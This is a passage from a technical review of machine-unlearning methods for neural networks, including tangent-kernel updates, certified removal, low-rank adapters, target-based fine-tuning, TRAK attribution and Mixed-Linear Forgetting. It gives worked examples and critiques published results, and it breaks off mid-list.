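Fast-NTK stays within about two points of retraining for the two smaller transformers, including on 50 classes of ImageNet-R. It does worse on the convolutional networks. MobileNetV2 had a retain accuracy of 84.1% before the deletion. The update lowered this by more than three points, whereas retraining raised it slightly. The projection P is meant to prevent such losses.

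Compared with random relabelling, the benefit is usually larger on the retained training images than on held-out ones. With 500 CIFAR-10 images per class, the two methods are within a point of each other on held-out images, and random relabelling is slightly ahead on ResNet-110. They are also within a point for the two smaller transformers on 20 classes of ImageNet-R. On 50 classes, however, Fast-NTK leads by five points on ViT-Tiny and seven on ViT-Small. The relearn times of the two methods are similar in most settings. (The held-out images seem to include the forgotten class, which explains why retraining lowers held-out accuracy in every row.)

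Forget accuracy doesn't separate the methods. Fast-NTK scores between 0% and 0.2% in every setting in the workshop version, and random relabelling scores 0%. (The earlier preprint gives 3% for Fast-NTK in one setting where the later version has 0%.) Scoring zero on a whole class is easy. *Classification-Head Bias in Class-Level Machine Unlearning* (2026) does it for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 by lowering one number, the forgotten class's bias in the final layer. In *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, training only the final layer further on the retained CIFAR-10 classes cut forget accuracy to 0%, with retain accuracy at 93.2%, against 94.7% for full retraining. If Fast-NTK updates the final layer, as the weight counts suggest, that layer alone could account for its near-zero forget accuracy.

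Other tests of the one-step update on whole classes gave very different results. The full-kernel version that Hsu and colleagues ran reduced the network to guessing among the remaining classes. Bui and colleagues ran the update on their small clothing classifier and still measured 32% accuracy on the deleted class, with a standard deviation of 20 points over three runs. When they deleted a random 80% of the images, the update left accuracy on those images almost unchanged at 88.8%, while retraining lowered it to 85.4%. These differences suggest that the outcome depends heavily on the implementation and the network. Li and colleagues did not try deleting random images or run a membership attack, so their results provide little evidence about requests to remove particular photographs.

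### The claim of scaling to 88 million weights

Li and colleagues present Fast-NTK as an advance from 8 million weights and 500 images to 88 million weights and 5,000 images. The larger figures come from a test of ViT-Base on CIFAR-10, where the update came close to retraining on both retained and held-out images. But the update changed only about 44,000 of the 88 million weights. The test is useful because it shows that the calculation is possible in a large network when most of the weights are frozen, but it doesn't show that all 88 million weights can be linearised.

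The results on ImageNet-R are much weaker. Before any deletion, ViT-Base classified only 36.8% of the retained training images correctly with 20 classes and 15.4% with 50. With 20 classes, Fast-NTK raised accuracy on the retained images to 40.8%, above the retrained model's, but lowered accuracy on held-out images from 32.5% to 23.3%, whereas retraining lowered it only to 30.3%.

ViT-Base did much better without prompt tuning. When Li and colleagues froze the pre-trained network and trained only a new final layer, it fitted more than 99% of the retained images in both settings. The prompt tuning had probably stopped far too early or used poor settings. The 88-million-weight network is a poor test of unlearning on ImageNet-R because prompt tuning left it with little accuracy to preserve.

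The number of runs is also doubtful. Li and colleagues state that all results are averages over five runs, but they report an average relearn time of 46.5 epochs for the retrained ViT-Base on 5,000 images. Five whole numbers can't average 46.5, although two can. Some of the ImageNet-R figures have the same problem.

### What the frozen network already knew

Fast-NTK can remove only what fine-tuning put into the trainable weights. Li and colleagues used linear probing to test what the frozen part already contained. They trained a new final layer on the frozen features, which are the numbers the rest of the network passes to that layer, using the retained and forgotten images together.

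With the pre-trained ViT-Base, the probe recognised 99–100% of the images in the class chosen for deletion. With ViT-Small it recognised 66–80%, and with randomly initialised networks 15–55%. This is unsurprising because ImageNet-1k contains photographs of every class in ImageNet-R. The retrained model starts from the same features, so matching it doesn't mean matching a model that has never seen the class.

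After Fast-NTK, probing ViT-Base gave 0–2.5% accuracy on the forgotten class and about 87% on the retained images. Li and colleagues conclude that the method effectively removed knowledge of the class. That result is hard to believe if the new final layer was trained on labelled images of the class, because even random features did much better. *Forgotten but Recognizable* (2026) shows that a linear probe can recognise a class even in models retrained without it, and more easily when the model is more accurate. More likely, the final layer was trained only on retained images in this part of the test. *Do unlearning algorithms learn the right features?* (2026) trains final layers this way and gets almost zero forget accuracy for every unlearning method, even one whose original final layer still recognised the forgotten data.

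### Updating only the last layer

In the limiting case, the developer trains only the final layer. The network's outputs are exactly linear in that layer's weights, so linearising introduces no error. If φ(x) is the list of d features for image x, the Jacobian row for each class contains φ(x) in the entries for that class's weights and zeros elsewhere. With squared-error loss, all classes can therefore share a single d-by-d matrix. ResNet-18 has 512 features, so this matrix takes 1 MB for any number of images.

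Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2020) provide a formal guarantee for this case in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*. They train a linear classifier with a penalty on large weights. To delete one example, they move the trained weights w to

w + H⁻¹Δ,

where Δ is the deleted example's contribution to the gradient of the loss and H is the matrix of second derivatives over the retained examples. This is the Newton step on the retain loss. At the end of training the gradients of all the examples sum to zero, so the retained ones sum to −Δ. Inverting H takes about d³ operations per request, and the developer can compute most of H in advance.

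The step gives exactly the retrained weights for the squared error, but it leaves a small error for logistic regression, the usual choice for classification, because the second derivatives change as the weights change. Even a tiny error can reveal a deletion. If a feature was nonzero only in the deleted example, retraining with the penalty would set that feature's weight to zero, so a nonzero weight shows that the example was once in the training data.

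Guo and colleagues hide the error by adding a random linear term to the loss during the original training. After each deletion, they compute an upper bound on the remaining gradient and add it to a running total. The model meets the (ε, δ) definition of unlearning as long as the total stays below a threshold set by the amount of noise. Once the total exceeds the threshold, they retrain the model. The worst-case bound grows in proportion to the number of examples deleted if they are deleted one at a time, but with the square of that number if they are deleted in a single batch, because the batch step computes H only once.

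They tested the method on a million scene photographs in ten classes, with features from a network pre-trained on Instagram images. Allowing for more than 10,000 deletions at ε = 1 lowered test accuracy from 88.6% to 83.3%. Each deletion took 0.48 seconds, while retraining the final layer took 124 seconds.

The guarantee requires that the features contain nothing that has to be forgotten. Guo and colleagues meet this condition by training the feature network on public data, but people whose photographs were public can also ask for deletion. Their other option is to train the feature network with differential privacy, which adds its ε and δ to those of the final layer. With a total ε of about 0.1, this gave 71.2% accuracy on photographs of house numbers, far above the 22.7% of a fully private network but well below the accuracy of ordinary training.

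Hsu and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on all of CIFAR-10, deleted half of one class, and retrained only the final layer and the last two residual blocks from scratch on the retained images. The resulting model still classified 98.9% of the forgotten images correctly, compared with 90.5% for a fully retrained model. A membership attack identified 99% of them as training data, compared with 77.5% after full retraining. The retrained layers were trained only on retained images, so the information must have come from the earlier layers, which had been trained on the forgotten images too.

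### Low-rank adapters

Developers of large language models often fine-tune them with low-rank adaptation (LoRA). They freeze a weight matrix and train two thin matrices whose product they add to it. For a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix and a rank of 8, this means training 65,536 weights instead of 16.8 million. Earlier work cited in *Where You Backpropagate Matters* (2026) gives some theoretical reason to linearise these adapters, because it bounds the difference between LoRA's tangent kernel and that of full fine-tuning.

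Even so, the matrices can be too large to store. Bui and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, a language model with seven billion weights, to sort 120,000 news articles into four classes. With 1.06 million adapter weights, the kernel would take up 0.9 TB and JᵀJ 4.5 TB. They therefore used a version of their Newton method that works on small batches and multiplies the matrix of second derivatives by vectors without storing it. Removing one class in three stages took 85 seconds per stage, compared with 4,792 seconds for retraining. After the last stage, test accuracy was 70.3%, compared with 70.6% for retraining, but accuracy on the forgotten class was still 16.5%, with a standard deviation of 15 points.

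Some newer methods replace the matrix with its diagonal, which needs only one number per weight. *Lacuna Inc. at SemEval-2025 Task 4* (2025) does this for language models with LoRA, using the diagonal of the Fisher matrix on the retain set. In *Obliviate*, Prakash, Singh and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to recommender systems, approximating the curvature with the running averages of squared gradients that Adam already stores. They then compute a Newton-style change to the weights, compress it into low-rank adapters, and train the adapters further to rank deleted items lower and preserve other recommendations.

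A diagonal approximation loses much of what the projection P does. Suppose the retained example has Jacobian row (1, 1) and the forgotten one has (1, 0). A step along (1, −1) changes the forgotten output and leaves the retained one alone. But the retained diagonal has the same entry for both weights, so rescaling the forgotten row by it still gives a step along (1, 0), which changes both outputs. The further training in *Obliviate* can repair some of this damage. It could also hide a sign error in the theorem, which subtracts H⁻¹g, where g is the gradient on the deleted data. The proof gives a plus sign, as does the formula of Guo and colleagues. The step as printed would make the model fit the deleted data better.

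*RapidUn* (2025) estimates how strongly pairs of examples influence one another, uses these estimates to weight the examples, and then trains only the LoRA adapters. The number of pairs still grows with the square of the number of examples, so the method relies on small samples of the forget and retain data.

Other researchers keep a projection but apply it to a layer's inputs instead of the Jacobian. *Null-Space Constrained Low-Rank Adaptation for Response-Specified Large Language Model Unlearning* (2026) restricts each adapter to input directions barely present in the retained texts. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) builds a similar projection for small matrices inserted into selected blocks of a language model. If changing a layer leaves its output the same for every retained input, the outputs of all later layers also stay the same for those inputs. This result doesn't depend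 on a linear approximation. For a layer with 4,096 inputs, the projection takes up 67 MB regardless of the number of examples.

In practice, a large retain set uses nearly all of the 4,096 directions to some extent, so the protection is approximate. The projection also doesn't determine what the model should output on the forgotten data. The one-step update is meant to match the retrained model's predictions, whereas the null-space LoRA method trains the model towards a response that the developer specifies.

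## Predicting a retrained model's outputs and training towards them

The one-step update adds a computed change to the network's weights, so any error in the tangent approximation enters the weights too, and no later step corrects it. Some newer methods use a linear approximation only to predict what a retrained model would output on certain examples, then fine-tune the real network until it gives those outputs.

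The toy network sin(wx) shows the difference between taking a single step along the tangent and training towards a target output. Suppose training on all the data took the weight to 1.5, and retraining would take it to 1.1. For x = 1, the output should fall from 0.997 to 0.891. The slope at w = 1.5 is only 0.07, so a single step along the tangent lowers the weight by about 1.5, which takes both the weight and the output to roughly zero. Gradient descent towards a target of 0.891 recomputes the slope at every step and settles at the correct weight.

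Fine-tuning can't correct errors in the targets. It also guarantees nothing about the model's outputs on examples without targets, because many weight vectors can produce the same outputs on a limited set of images.

### Fine-tuning with the right targets

Georgiev, Rinberg and colleagues (2024), in *Attribute-to-Delete*, tested the fine-tuning separately by using the true outputs of retrained models as targets. They fine-tuned the original network on the forget set and a random sample of the retain set, minimising the squared distance between its class scores and those of the retrained model. This procedure, called oracle matching, can't serve as an unlearning method because it needs the retrained model.

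The experiments used ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-18 on Living-17, a subset of ImageNet with 17 kinds of animal. For each image, they compared the margins (the score of the correct class relative to the others) of 100 unlearned networks with those of 100 retrained ones. This test detects images that a method has forgotten too little or too much, even when the two errors cancel out in the average.

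Oracle matching came close to retraining with less than 5% of the compute. A new network had to be trained for more than 60% of the full training time to do as well on the forget set. Matching the retrained model's outputs on a sample of about 4% of the training set was enough to match them on most of the other retained images too.

Methods that simply raise the loss on the forget set have no target output for each image, although the right loss differs between images. Georgiev and colleagues tracked individual images during unlearning with SCRUB, a widely used method of this kind. The images reached the right output at different times, and many then moved past it. Images rarely moved past the right output with oracle matching, so when to stop mattered much less.

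Targets on the forget set also speed up the fine-tuning, for a reason that a linear model with a penalty λ on large weights makes clear. In a direction that no retained example uses, each step of ordinary training on the retain set multiplies the distance to the retrained weights by

1 − 2ηλ,

where η is the learning rate. Oracle matching multiplies it by 1 − 2ημ, where μ measures how strongly the forgotten examples use that direction. With η = 0.1, λ = 0.01 and μ = 1, ordinary training still has 96% of the distance left after 20 steps, and oracle matching has 1%.

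Most of the required change lies in such directions. In a simulation with 100 examples and 400 weights, less than 0.01% of the weight change needed to delete five examples lay in directions that the retained examples used. The projection P in the one-step update reflects the same geometry.

### New labels from the final layer

A practical method has to obtain the targets without retraining. Yang, He and colleagues (2024), in *MUSO*, derive them for a model that is linear in its weights and has fixed features φ(x). Let w₀ be the starting weights, w_all the weights after training on everything, and P the projection from the one-step update, with the features in place of Jacobian rows. The new label for a forgotten example x is

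φ(x) · [w₀ + (I − P)(w_all − w₀)].

The expression in square brackets is the retrained model's weight vector. Since w_all already fits the retained examples, keeping only the part of its movement that those examples can produce gives the shortest movement that fits them. The new label is therefore the retrained model's prediction. In the earlier two-weight example, the expression changes (1, 2) to (1, 0), so the forgotten example, with features (1, 1), gets the label 1 instead of 3. Fine-tuning from (1, 2) on both examples then leads to (1, 0).

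Yang and colleagues prove that this recovers the retrained weights exactly if the model has more weights than examples and every training run ends at the perfect fit nearest its starting point. The developer must also have saved w₀. Under these conditions, however, the developer could install the bracketed weights directly and skip the fine-tuning. The new labels are useful only when the features change during training, a case the theorem doesn't cover.

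A test on 600 handwritten threes and sevens, with 5,000 random features, agreed with the proof. When a whole class was deleted, the mean squared difference from the retrained weights fell from 0.1027 to 0.0001. Giving the forgotten images random labels brought accuracy on them to 6.5%, close to the retrained model's 5.3%, but slightly increased the difference in weights, to 0.1037.

For a real network, Yang and colleagues treat the final layer as the linear model and all earlier layers as the features. The algorithm repeats four steps:

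1. Compute the features of the forgotten images and of a sample of retained images, usually 20% of the training set.
2. Compute the projection from the sampled features.
3. Calculate new labels for the forgotten images, with a correction for any difference between the original final layer's outputs and the true labels.
4. Fine-tune the network on the retained images with their original labels and the forgotten images with the new ones.

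With ResNet-18, the only matrix to invert is 512 by 512. Yang and colleagues warn that another step takes time proportional to the square of the sample size, which would be a problem with millions of images. But if Z holds one column of features per sampled image, I − P is approximately ZZᵀ(ZZᵀ + λI)⁻¹, and computing it in this order takes time proportional only to the number of images.

It is less clear why the method works in a real network. A 20% sample of CIFAR-100 contains 10,000 images, which probably use all 512 feature directions to some extent. I − P is then almost the identity, and the expression in brackets is almost w_all. Even with the correction, training on the first set of labels would cause hardly any forgetting. Yet MUSO cut accuracy on deleted classes to 0%, so something outside the theory must account for part of its effect.

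The table shows some of the results for ResNet-18, in percent. The attack score appears to be the share of forgotten images that a membership attack classifies as training data. For the second row, the researchers combined the 100 classes into 20 groups and deleted one of the original classes from its group.

| Deleted images | Forget accuracy: retrained | Forget accuracy: MUSO | Attack score: retrained | Attack score: MUSO | Attack score: random labels |
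|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The class "sea" | 0.0 | 0.0 | 25.6 | 24.5 | 5.9 |
| "Sea" within a larger class | 82.4 | 88.8 | 59.1 | 55.9 | 0.0 |
| Random 1% | 75.3 | 76.2 | 55.4 | 19.7 | 10.3 |
| Random 10% | 74.7 | 73.1 | 54.6 | 18.3 | 4.0 |

MUSO is close to retraining when the forgotten images come from the same class. When they are chosen at random, the attack flags only about a third as many as it does after retraining, so MUSO's outputs on them differ from a retrained model's even though its accuracy on them is similar. Requests from individuals are more likely to resemble random deletions than the removal of a class.

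Yang and colleagues write that earlier tangent-kernel methods can typically handle only a few hundred examples. That fits the original experiments, which used 500 images, but Hsu and colleagues later ran the full update on 1,000, and Li and colleagues ran theirs on 5,000 by training only a small part of the network. MUSO runs on the 50,000 images of CIFAR-100 because it linearises only the final layer, so its results provide little evidence about tangent kernels at that size.

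### Tangent-kernel targets for forecasts

*On Unlearning for Time-series Forecasting* (October 2026) describes a method that uses the tangent kernel to set targets. Its models forecast the next value of a series from a window of past values, so one measurement appears in many training examples. With a 24-hour window and a forecast one hour ahead, deleting a single hour affects 25 examples. The method puts every affected example in the forget set.

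Random or zero labels make poor targets here because a forecast has to be a plausible number. The method therefore fits a tangent-kernel model to the retained examples, using a Nyström approximation to reduce computation and averaging over several randomly initialised networks. This model's prediction for each forgotten window is a first estimate of the retrained network's forecast.

To correct the linearisation error, the method fits a second kernel model to all the data and subtracts its predictions from those of the trained network. A small diffusion model, which generates outputs by gradually removing noise, learns to predict this difference from the window, the kernel prediction and a score for how unusual the window is. At deletion time, the diffusion model estimates the difference for each forgotten window, and the method adds this estimate to the retained-data kernel prediction to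 get the target. The network then trains on these targets and on the real values of retained examples.

The tests used small transformers and four data sets: air pollution, road traffic, brain signals and motion-sensor readings. Each data set provided ten series or people, with a separate model for each and three deletion requests per model. The table gives the typical distance from the retrained network's forecasts on the forgotten windows, as a percentage of the standard deviation of the training values.

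| Data | Untouched model | Kernel targets alone | Kernel targets with correction | Best other method | Unlearning time (s) | Retraining time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air pollution | 6.6 | 5.2 | 4.6 | 7.6 | 11.7 | 26.3 |
| Traffic | 15.6 | 11.4 | 9.9 | 12.0 | 4.3 | 12.5 |
| Brain signals | 5.2 | 4.3 | 3.8 | 8.6 | 2.3 | 8.9 |
| Motion | 12.0 | 9.8 | 9.8 | 11.7 | 5.7 | 32.4 |

The kernel targets alone account for 65–97% of the improvement over the untouched model, but most of the distance to the retrained model remains. Some of that distance must come from random variation between training runs, though the table does not show how much.

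A simpler correction might do as well as the diffusion model. It would take the difference between the kernel predictions with and without the forget set and add it to the trained network's forecast. The ablations compare the diffusion model with no correction, a small neural network and a standard statistical forecasting model, but not with this option. The diffusion model also trains on the windows that the developer later has to delete, so keeping it for future requests means keeping something derived from that data.

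Unlearning worked less well for longer forecasts. When the models predicted six steps of the brain signals, unlearning left them slightly further from the retrained models than the untouched models were (11.0% against 10.7%). Unlearning took 13 seconds, more than the 9 seconds that retraining took for shorter forecasts of the same signals. The three-step results show a similar failure (6.7% against 5.2%), but the 5.2% is identical to the untouched models' figure for a single step, so it may be a copying error.

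*On Unlearning for Time-series Forecasting* acknowledges that computing requirements may grow with longer sequences, more variables and larger networks, and that the method offers no formal or legal guarantee of erasure. The method also assumes that a deletion barely changes the overall data. Since retraining never takes more than about 35 seconds in these experiments, they are a better test of the targets' quality than of the time saved.

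### Compressing each gradient to a few thousand numbers

For larger data sets, random projection reduces the computation needed to predict outputs. *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) uses it for data attribution, which estimates how much each training example contributed to a model's output on some input. The method linearises the trained network and multiplies each example's gradient by a random matrix with p rows and k columns, which compresses the gradient from p numbers to k. A theorem by Johnson and Lindenstrauss guarantees that this approximately preserves the inner products between gradients, which are the entries of the tangent kernel.

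A classifier with c classes normally needs c gradients per example. Park and colleagues need only one, because they describe each prediction by the single number

f = log(p_y / (1 − p_y)),

where p_y is the probability that the network gives the correct class. The cross-entropy loss is then log(1 + e^(−f)), the same as in a two-class logistic regression.

Let φ(x) be the compressed gradient for an input x, and let Φ be the table of all n compressed training gradients, with one row per example. The estimated contribution of training example i to the output on x is

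φ(x)ᵀ (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ φᵢ (1 − pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the probability of the correct class for example i. Examples that the network already classifies with confidence therefore contribute little. Park and colleagues average these estimates over several networks, each trained on a random part of the data, and shrink small values to zero. They also leave out the curvature of the loss, which made little difference to the results. Golatkar and colleagues had made a similar simplification.

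The stored table has nk entries, and the matrix to invert is k by k. For the 1.28 million images of ImageNet-1k and k = 4,096, the table takes

1.28 million × 4,096 × 4 bytes ≈ 21 GB,

and the matrix takes 67 MB. The full tangent kernel would take 6.6 million TB. Most of the remaining work is the projection itself. For 11 million weights, it takes about 90 billion operations per image, several times as many as computing the gradient. The random matrix would fill 180 GB, so a program has to generate it in pieces. Each additional network in the average needs its own 21 GB table.

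This compression loses several kinds of information:

- **The other outputs.** One gradient per image describes the correct class against all the rest. Keeping a gradient for each of the 1,000 classes would take 21 TB.
- **Precision.** For two unrelated gradients of length 1, the true similarity is zero, but the compressed one typically differs from zero by about 1/√k, or 1.6%. Halving this error takes four times the storage.
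- **Independent directions.** A linear model with 4,096 weights can't fit 1.28 million unrelated labels, and the retained gradients probably leave no direction free for the projection P.
- **An efficient weight change.** A developer could convert a step in the compressed model back into real weights, but it would follow random directions. With 11 million weights, it would be about √(11 million / 4,096) ≈ 52 times as long as the direct step, probably too long for the tangent approximation.

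The last of these losses matters much less if the compressed model only has to predict outputs and ordinary fine-tuning then changes the weights.

Park and colleagues tested their estimates on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and a language task by training networks on random halves of the data and comparing the predicted outputs with the real ones. Their method matched datamodels, an earlier attribution method that trains thousands of networks, with over 100 times less computation on average. This test doesn't establish accuracy for unlearning, because deleting half the data at random is a different task from deleting a few related photographs.

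### Attribution estimates as unlearning targets

Georgiev and colleagues combined attribution with their fine-tuning procedure. Their main version uses datamodels, which represent a network's output on an image as a sum of contributions from the training examples. To estimate these contributions, they trained 20,000 networks on random halves of the training set and fitted a sparse linear regression to the outputs. The target for an image x is then

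f(x; w_all) − Σ βᵢ(x),

where the sum runs over the forgotten examples and βᵢ(x) is the contribution of example i. If the original score is 6 and two forgotten photographs contributed 1.5 and 0.5, the target is 4. The network then trains towards these targets on the forget set and a sample of the retain set.

The nine CIFAR-10 forget sets ranged from ten random images to hundreds of related images, such as dogs facing the same way. Three more sets came from Living-17, with 200 or 500 images each. The fine-tuned networks had margin distributions close to those of fully retrained networks and kept their accuracy on retained and test images. Several earlier methods did worse overall than leaving the network unchanged. The largest remaining errors were on retained images, possibly because the fine-tuning undoes some of the original overfitting.

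Leaving out the contributions between different examples made the targets clearly worse for forget sets of related images, because similar photographs reinforce one another and deleting them together has a larger effect. For random forget sets, targets that included only each image's contribution to its own output were just as good.

The published comparison leaves out the compute needed to build the estimator, on the grounds that a developer builds it only once. Training 20,000 networks, each on half the data, takes about as much compute as 10,000 full training runs. Each deletion request saves less than one run, so the estimator would have to serve more than 10,000 separate requests before it saved compute overall. Georgiev and colleagues found that 1,000 networks were enough for effective unlearning, which lowers the number of requests to a little over 500.

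The TRAK estimates used 300 saved networks and about 16,000 numbers per gradient. They took roughly as much compute as ten training runs, a thousandth of what the full datamodels took. The results matched retraining less closely than with the full datamodels, but still much more closely than those of the earlier methods. TRAK therefore makes the approach plausible for a developer who expects dozens of separate requests, but for a single request retraining would take less compute.

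Georgiev and colleagues tested only one deletion at a time and expect that the estimator may need recalibrating after many updates. The estimator also derives from networks trained on the forgotten data, so a developer who keeps it for later requests keeps information about people who have already asked for deletion.

None of the experiments with MUSO, the forecasting method or *Attribute-to-Delete* compares the method with the one-step kernel update. Training towards predicted outputs should tolerate linearisation error better than changing the weights directly, but these experiments don't measure by how much.

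### Language models

Park and colleagues also applied TRAK to language models. They traced the predictions of BERT, fine-tuned to judge whether a passage answers a question, and facts produced by mT5-small, which has 300 million weights, to training texts. In both cases they used the linearised model only for analysis and did not compute a forgetting update.

The compression suits large models. For a model with eight billion weights, it reduces each gradient from 32 GB to 4,096 numbers, which take up 16 KB. But computing a gradient for every training text would still take roughly as much compute as the original training, because developers often pass through most of the pre-training data only about once.

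The targets are a harder problem. Georgiev and colleagues say their method does not yet extend to language modelling, because estimating every output separately would take too much computation. A language model has one output for each possible next token (a word or part of a word), often more than 100,000. Fine-tuning a model to match a retrained one requires estimating both how much less likely the original token should become and which other tokens should become more likely. TRAK produces a single number, which can be used to estimate only the first.

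*RapidUn*, the influence-based method for low-rank adapters, computes a forgetting update but avoids this problem because it uses its estimates only to weight examples, not to predict a retrained model's outputs.

Fine-tuned classifiers are an easier case. For the four-class news classifier that Bui and colleagues built from Llama-2-7B, storing a compressed gradient for every article and class would take about 8 GB with k = 4,096, compared with 0.9 TB for the full kernel. With only four outputs per article, a developer could predict them all and train the adapters towards this complete set of targets.

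## Training a linearised network with Jacobian-vector products

Predicting outputs and fine-tuning towards them limits the harm from linearisation error, but the error remains unless the deployed network is linear in its weights. Mixed-Linear Forgetting, which Golatkar and colleagues introduced after their kernel method, avoids this error by deploying the linearised network itself. It also needs no kernel, so the computation per pass grows only in proportion to the number of examples.

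### Core weights and user weights

The core weights w_c come from ordinary cross-entropy training on data that nobody will ask to delete, and then stay fixed. The developer trains only the user weights u on the deletable data. The model's output is

f(x; w_c) + J(x)u,

where J(x) is the Jacobian at the core weights. This is the linearised network from the start, with w_c as the starting weights and u as the movement away from them. The user weights start at zero and minimise

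L(u) = (1/2n) Σ ‖f(xᵢ; w_c) + J(xᵢ)u − yᵢ‖² + (μ/2)‖u‖².

The first term is the squared error averaged over the n examples, and the second is a penalty of strength μ. In the experiments, the target y is 5 for the correct class and 0 for the others.

Because L is quadratic in u, its gradient changes at a constant rate, given by the matrix of second derivatives H. If uᵣ minimises the loss on the retain set, then the gradient of that loss at any other point u is exactly H(u − uᵣ). The Newton step

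u − H⁻¹∇Lᵣ(u)

therefore leads to uᵣ from any starting point. It doesn't matter how long the original training ran or in what order it used the examples. The kernel update, by contrast, has to predict where the training of a non-linear network would have ended. The penalty is essential here, because it gives H an inverse and leaves only one minimum.

The step is exact in that it reaches the minimum. Retraining by stochastic gradient descent (SGD) only gets close to it, and a developer with millions of user weights can't compute H⁻¹ exactly either.

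### Carrying the product through the layers

Training requires J(x)u for every image. For a ResNet-50 with 25 million linearised weights and 256 classes, J(x) would take up about 26 GB for a single image, but the product J(x)u is only 256 numbers. They are the rates at which the outputs change as the weights start to move along u. A program can compute them in a modified forward pass, in which each layer passes on both its ordinary output and that output's rate of change.

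Suppose a layer multiplies its input h by the core weights W, and U holds the corresponding user weights. If ḣ is the change in the input, the change in the layer's output is

Uh + Wḣ.

The first term comes from this layer's own user weights, and the second comes from the changes in earlier layers. At an activation function, the program multiplies the change by the function's slope.

Take a network with one input, two hidden units and one output. Its core weights are (1, −1) in the first layer and (3, 1) in the second, and its user weights are (0.1, 0.2) and (0.1, 0.5). The activation is a leaky ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and here multiplies negative ones by 0.1. For the input 2, the pass goes as follows:

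| Stage | Ordinary value | Change along the user weights |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 2 | 0 |
| Hidden units before activation | (2, −2) | (0.2, 0.4) |
| Hidden units after activation | (2, −0.2) | (0.2, 0.04) |
| Output | 3 × 2 + 1 × (−0.2) = 5.8 | (0.1 × 2 − 0.5 × 0.2) + (3 × 0.2 + 1 × 0.04) = 0.74 |

The model outputs 5.8 + 0.74 = 6.54. Adding the user weights to the core weights of an ordinary network would give 6.58. The 0.04 difference comes from the product of the changes in the two layers, which linearisation ignores. This difference would be an error in the kernel method, but it isn't one here because the deployed model is itself linearised.

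Golatkar and colleagues estimate that this pass takes twice as much computation as an ordinary forward pass. Counting matrix multiplications gives a slightly higher figure. The first linearised layer needs two multiplications instead of one, and each later layer needs three (Wh, Uh and Wḣ). Layers before the first linearised one need only the ordinary pass, and the experiments linearised only the final layers of ResNet-50. To get the gradient, the program sends the prediction errors through an ordinary backward pass and adds μu.

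If the leaky ReLU were replaced with an ordinary one, the second hidden unit's user weights would have no effect on this input, because an ordinary ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and has a slope of zero there. With ordinary ReLUs, the linearised ResNet-50 was only slightly more accurate than a new final layer on frozen features. Switching to leaky ReLUs improved its accuracy, possibly because more user weights could then affect the output for each image.

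### Finding the forgetting step without the Hessian

The Newton step requires v = H⁻¹g, where g is the gradient of the retain loss at the current user weights. H is too large to store, but v is also the point that minimises

½vᵀHv − gᵀv,

because the gradient of this expression is Hv − g, which is zero when v = H⁻¹g. For the loss above,

vᵀHv = (1/nᵣ) Σ ‖J(xᵢ)v‖² + μ‖v‖²,

where the sum runs over the nᵣ retained examples. Each term needs only a Jacobian-vector product, so SGD can find v without forming H:

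1. Go through the retain set once to compute g exactly.
2. Start with v = 0. For each batch of retained examples, compute J(x)v with the modified forward pass.
3. Send the result through a backward pass, average over the batch, add μv and subtract g. This gives an estimate of Hv − g.
4. Move v a small step in the opposite direction, and repeat for a few passes through the data.
5. Subtract v from the user weights and add a little Gaussian noise to hide the remaining error.

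(The main text of the paper leaves out the factor 1/nᵣ in vᵀHv but keeps it in the gradient. Code that followed those formulas would take steps about nᵣ times too short wherever the data outweighs the penalty. The appendix includes the factor.)

In the earlier two-weight example with a penalty of 1, training on both data points gave the weights (1, 1), and retraining on the retained one gave (0.5, 0). Here H is [2 0; 0 1] and g is (1, 1). With a learning rate of 0.5, v moves from (0, 0) to (0.5, 0.5), then (0.5, 0.75), then (0.5, 0.875), and approaches (0.5, 1). Subtracting (0.5, 1) from (1, 1) gives the retrained weights.

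The second entry of v converges more slowly because the retained example doesn't use that weight, so only the penalty acts on it. In a large network, most of the change needed for forgetting can lie in such directions, where the curvature is just μ. For CIFAR-10, μ was 0.0005, and the learning rate started at 0.01 and halved after each pass. With batches of 64, three passes of plain SGD would cover less than 1% of the distance to the solution in those directions.

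Golatkar and colleagues used a momentum of 0.999, which carries over most of each step to the next and can multiply the effective learning rate by up to a thousand. It also makes v overshoot and oscillate, so the solution may still be inaccurate after three passes.

They also made the penalty 50 to 100 times stronger than in their accuracy comparison. In that comparison, the linearised ResNet-50 came close to an ordinary fine-tuned network and clearly beat a new final layer alone. But a stronger penalty makes forgetting easier and, if too strong, lowers accuracy. The comparison therefore doesn't establish how accurate the models in the forgetting experiments were. (The next section compares the accuracy of linearised and ordinary networks in general.)

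Estimating g from small batches instead of computing it exactly turns the procedure into ordinary fine-tuning on the retain set. Both versions worked, but for the same number of steps the exact gradient gave lower test error and left less information about the deleted images. With an exact g, random variation between batches enters only through J(x)v, which starts at zero. Fine-tuning failed on the ordinary networks in the kernel experiments, but it works on the linearised network because the retain loss has a single minimum.

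The procedure stores only a few vectors the same length as u, each of which takes 44 MB for 11 million weights. The time per pass grows linearly with the number of examples, whereas for the kernel it grows quadratically. Extra classes add little time because one pass handles all the outputs together. The number of passes can rise if the largest curvature grows relative to μ.

### Ten requests on six data sets

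Golatkar and colleagues tested the method with a ResNet-50 pre-trained on ImageNet. The six data sets were Caltech-256 (everyday objects), MIT-67 (indoor scenes), Stanford Dogs, CUB-200 (birds), FGVC Aircraft and CIFAR-10. They deleted a random 10% of the training images from each data set, in ten successive requests of 1%.

They compared the unlearned model with a linearised network retrained on the remaining images, adding the same kind of noise to both. They measured error on the three sets of images, relearn time, the success of a membership attack, and the distance between the two models' predicted probabilities. In the published plots, the unlearned model was close to the retrained one on all of these measures, while adding Fisher noise alone was not enough. The method also worked when they deleted an entire class from Caltech-256 or FGVC Aircraft in one request. This agreement is expected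 in theory for a quadratic loss, so the experiments mainly test whether a few passes of SGD can solve for the step accurately enough.

The results also depend on the core data. For birds and aircraft, the core set included 30% of the task's own training images, on the assumption that nobody would ask to delete them. On aircraft, using ImageNet alone gave higher test error and left more information after forgetting. The Stanford Dogs photographs come from ImageNet, so the core weights had probably already learned from many of the images chosen for deletion, and the forgetting step doesn't change those weights.

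The claimed speed-up is 16 to 25 times per request, because forgetting took two to three passes through the data and retraining took 50. This count leaves out several things:

- **The exact gradient.** Computing g takes another full pass.
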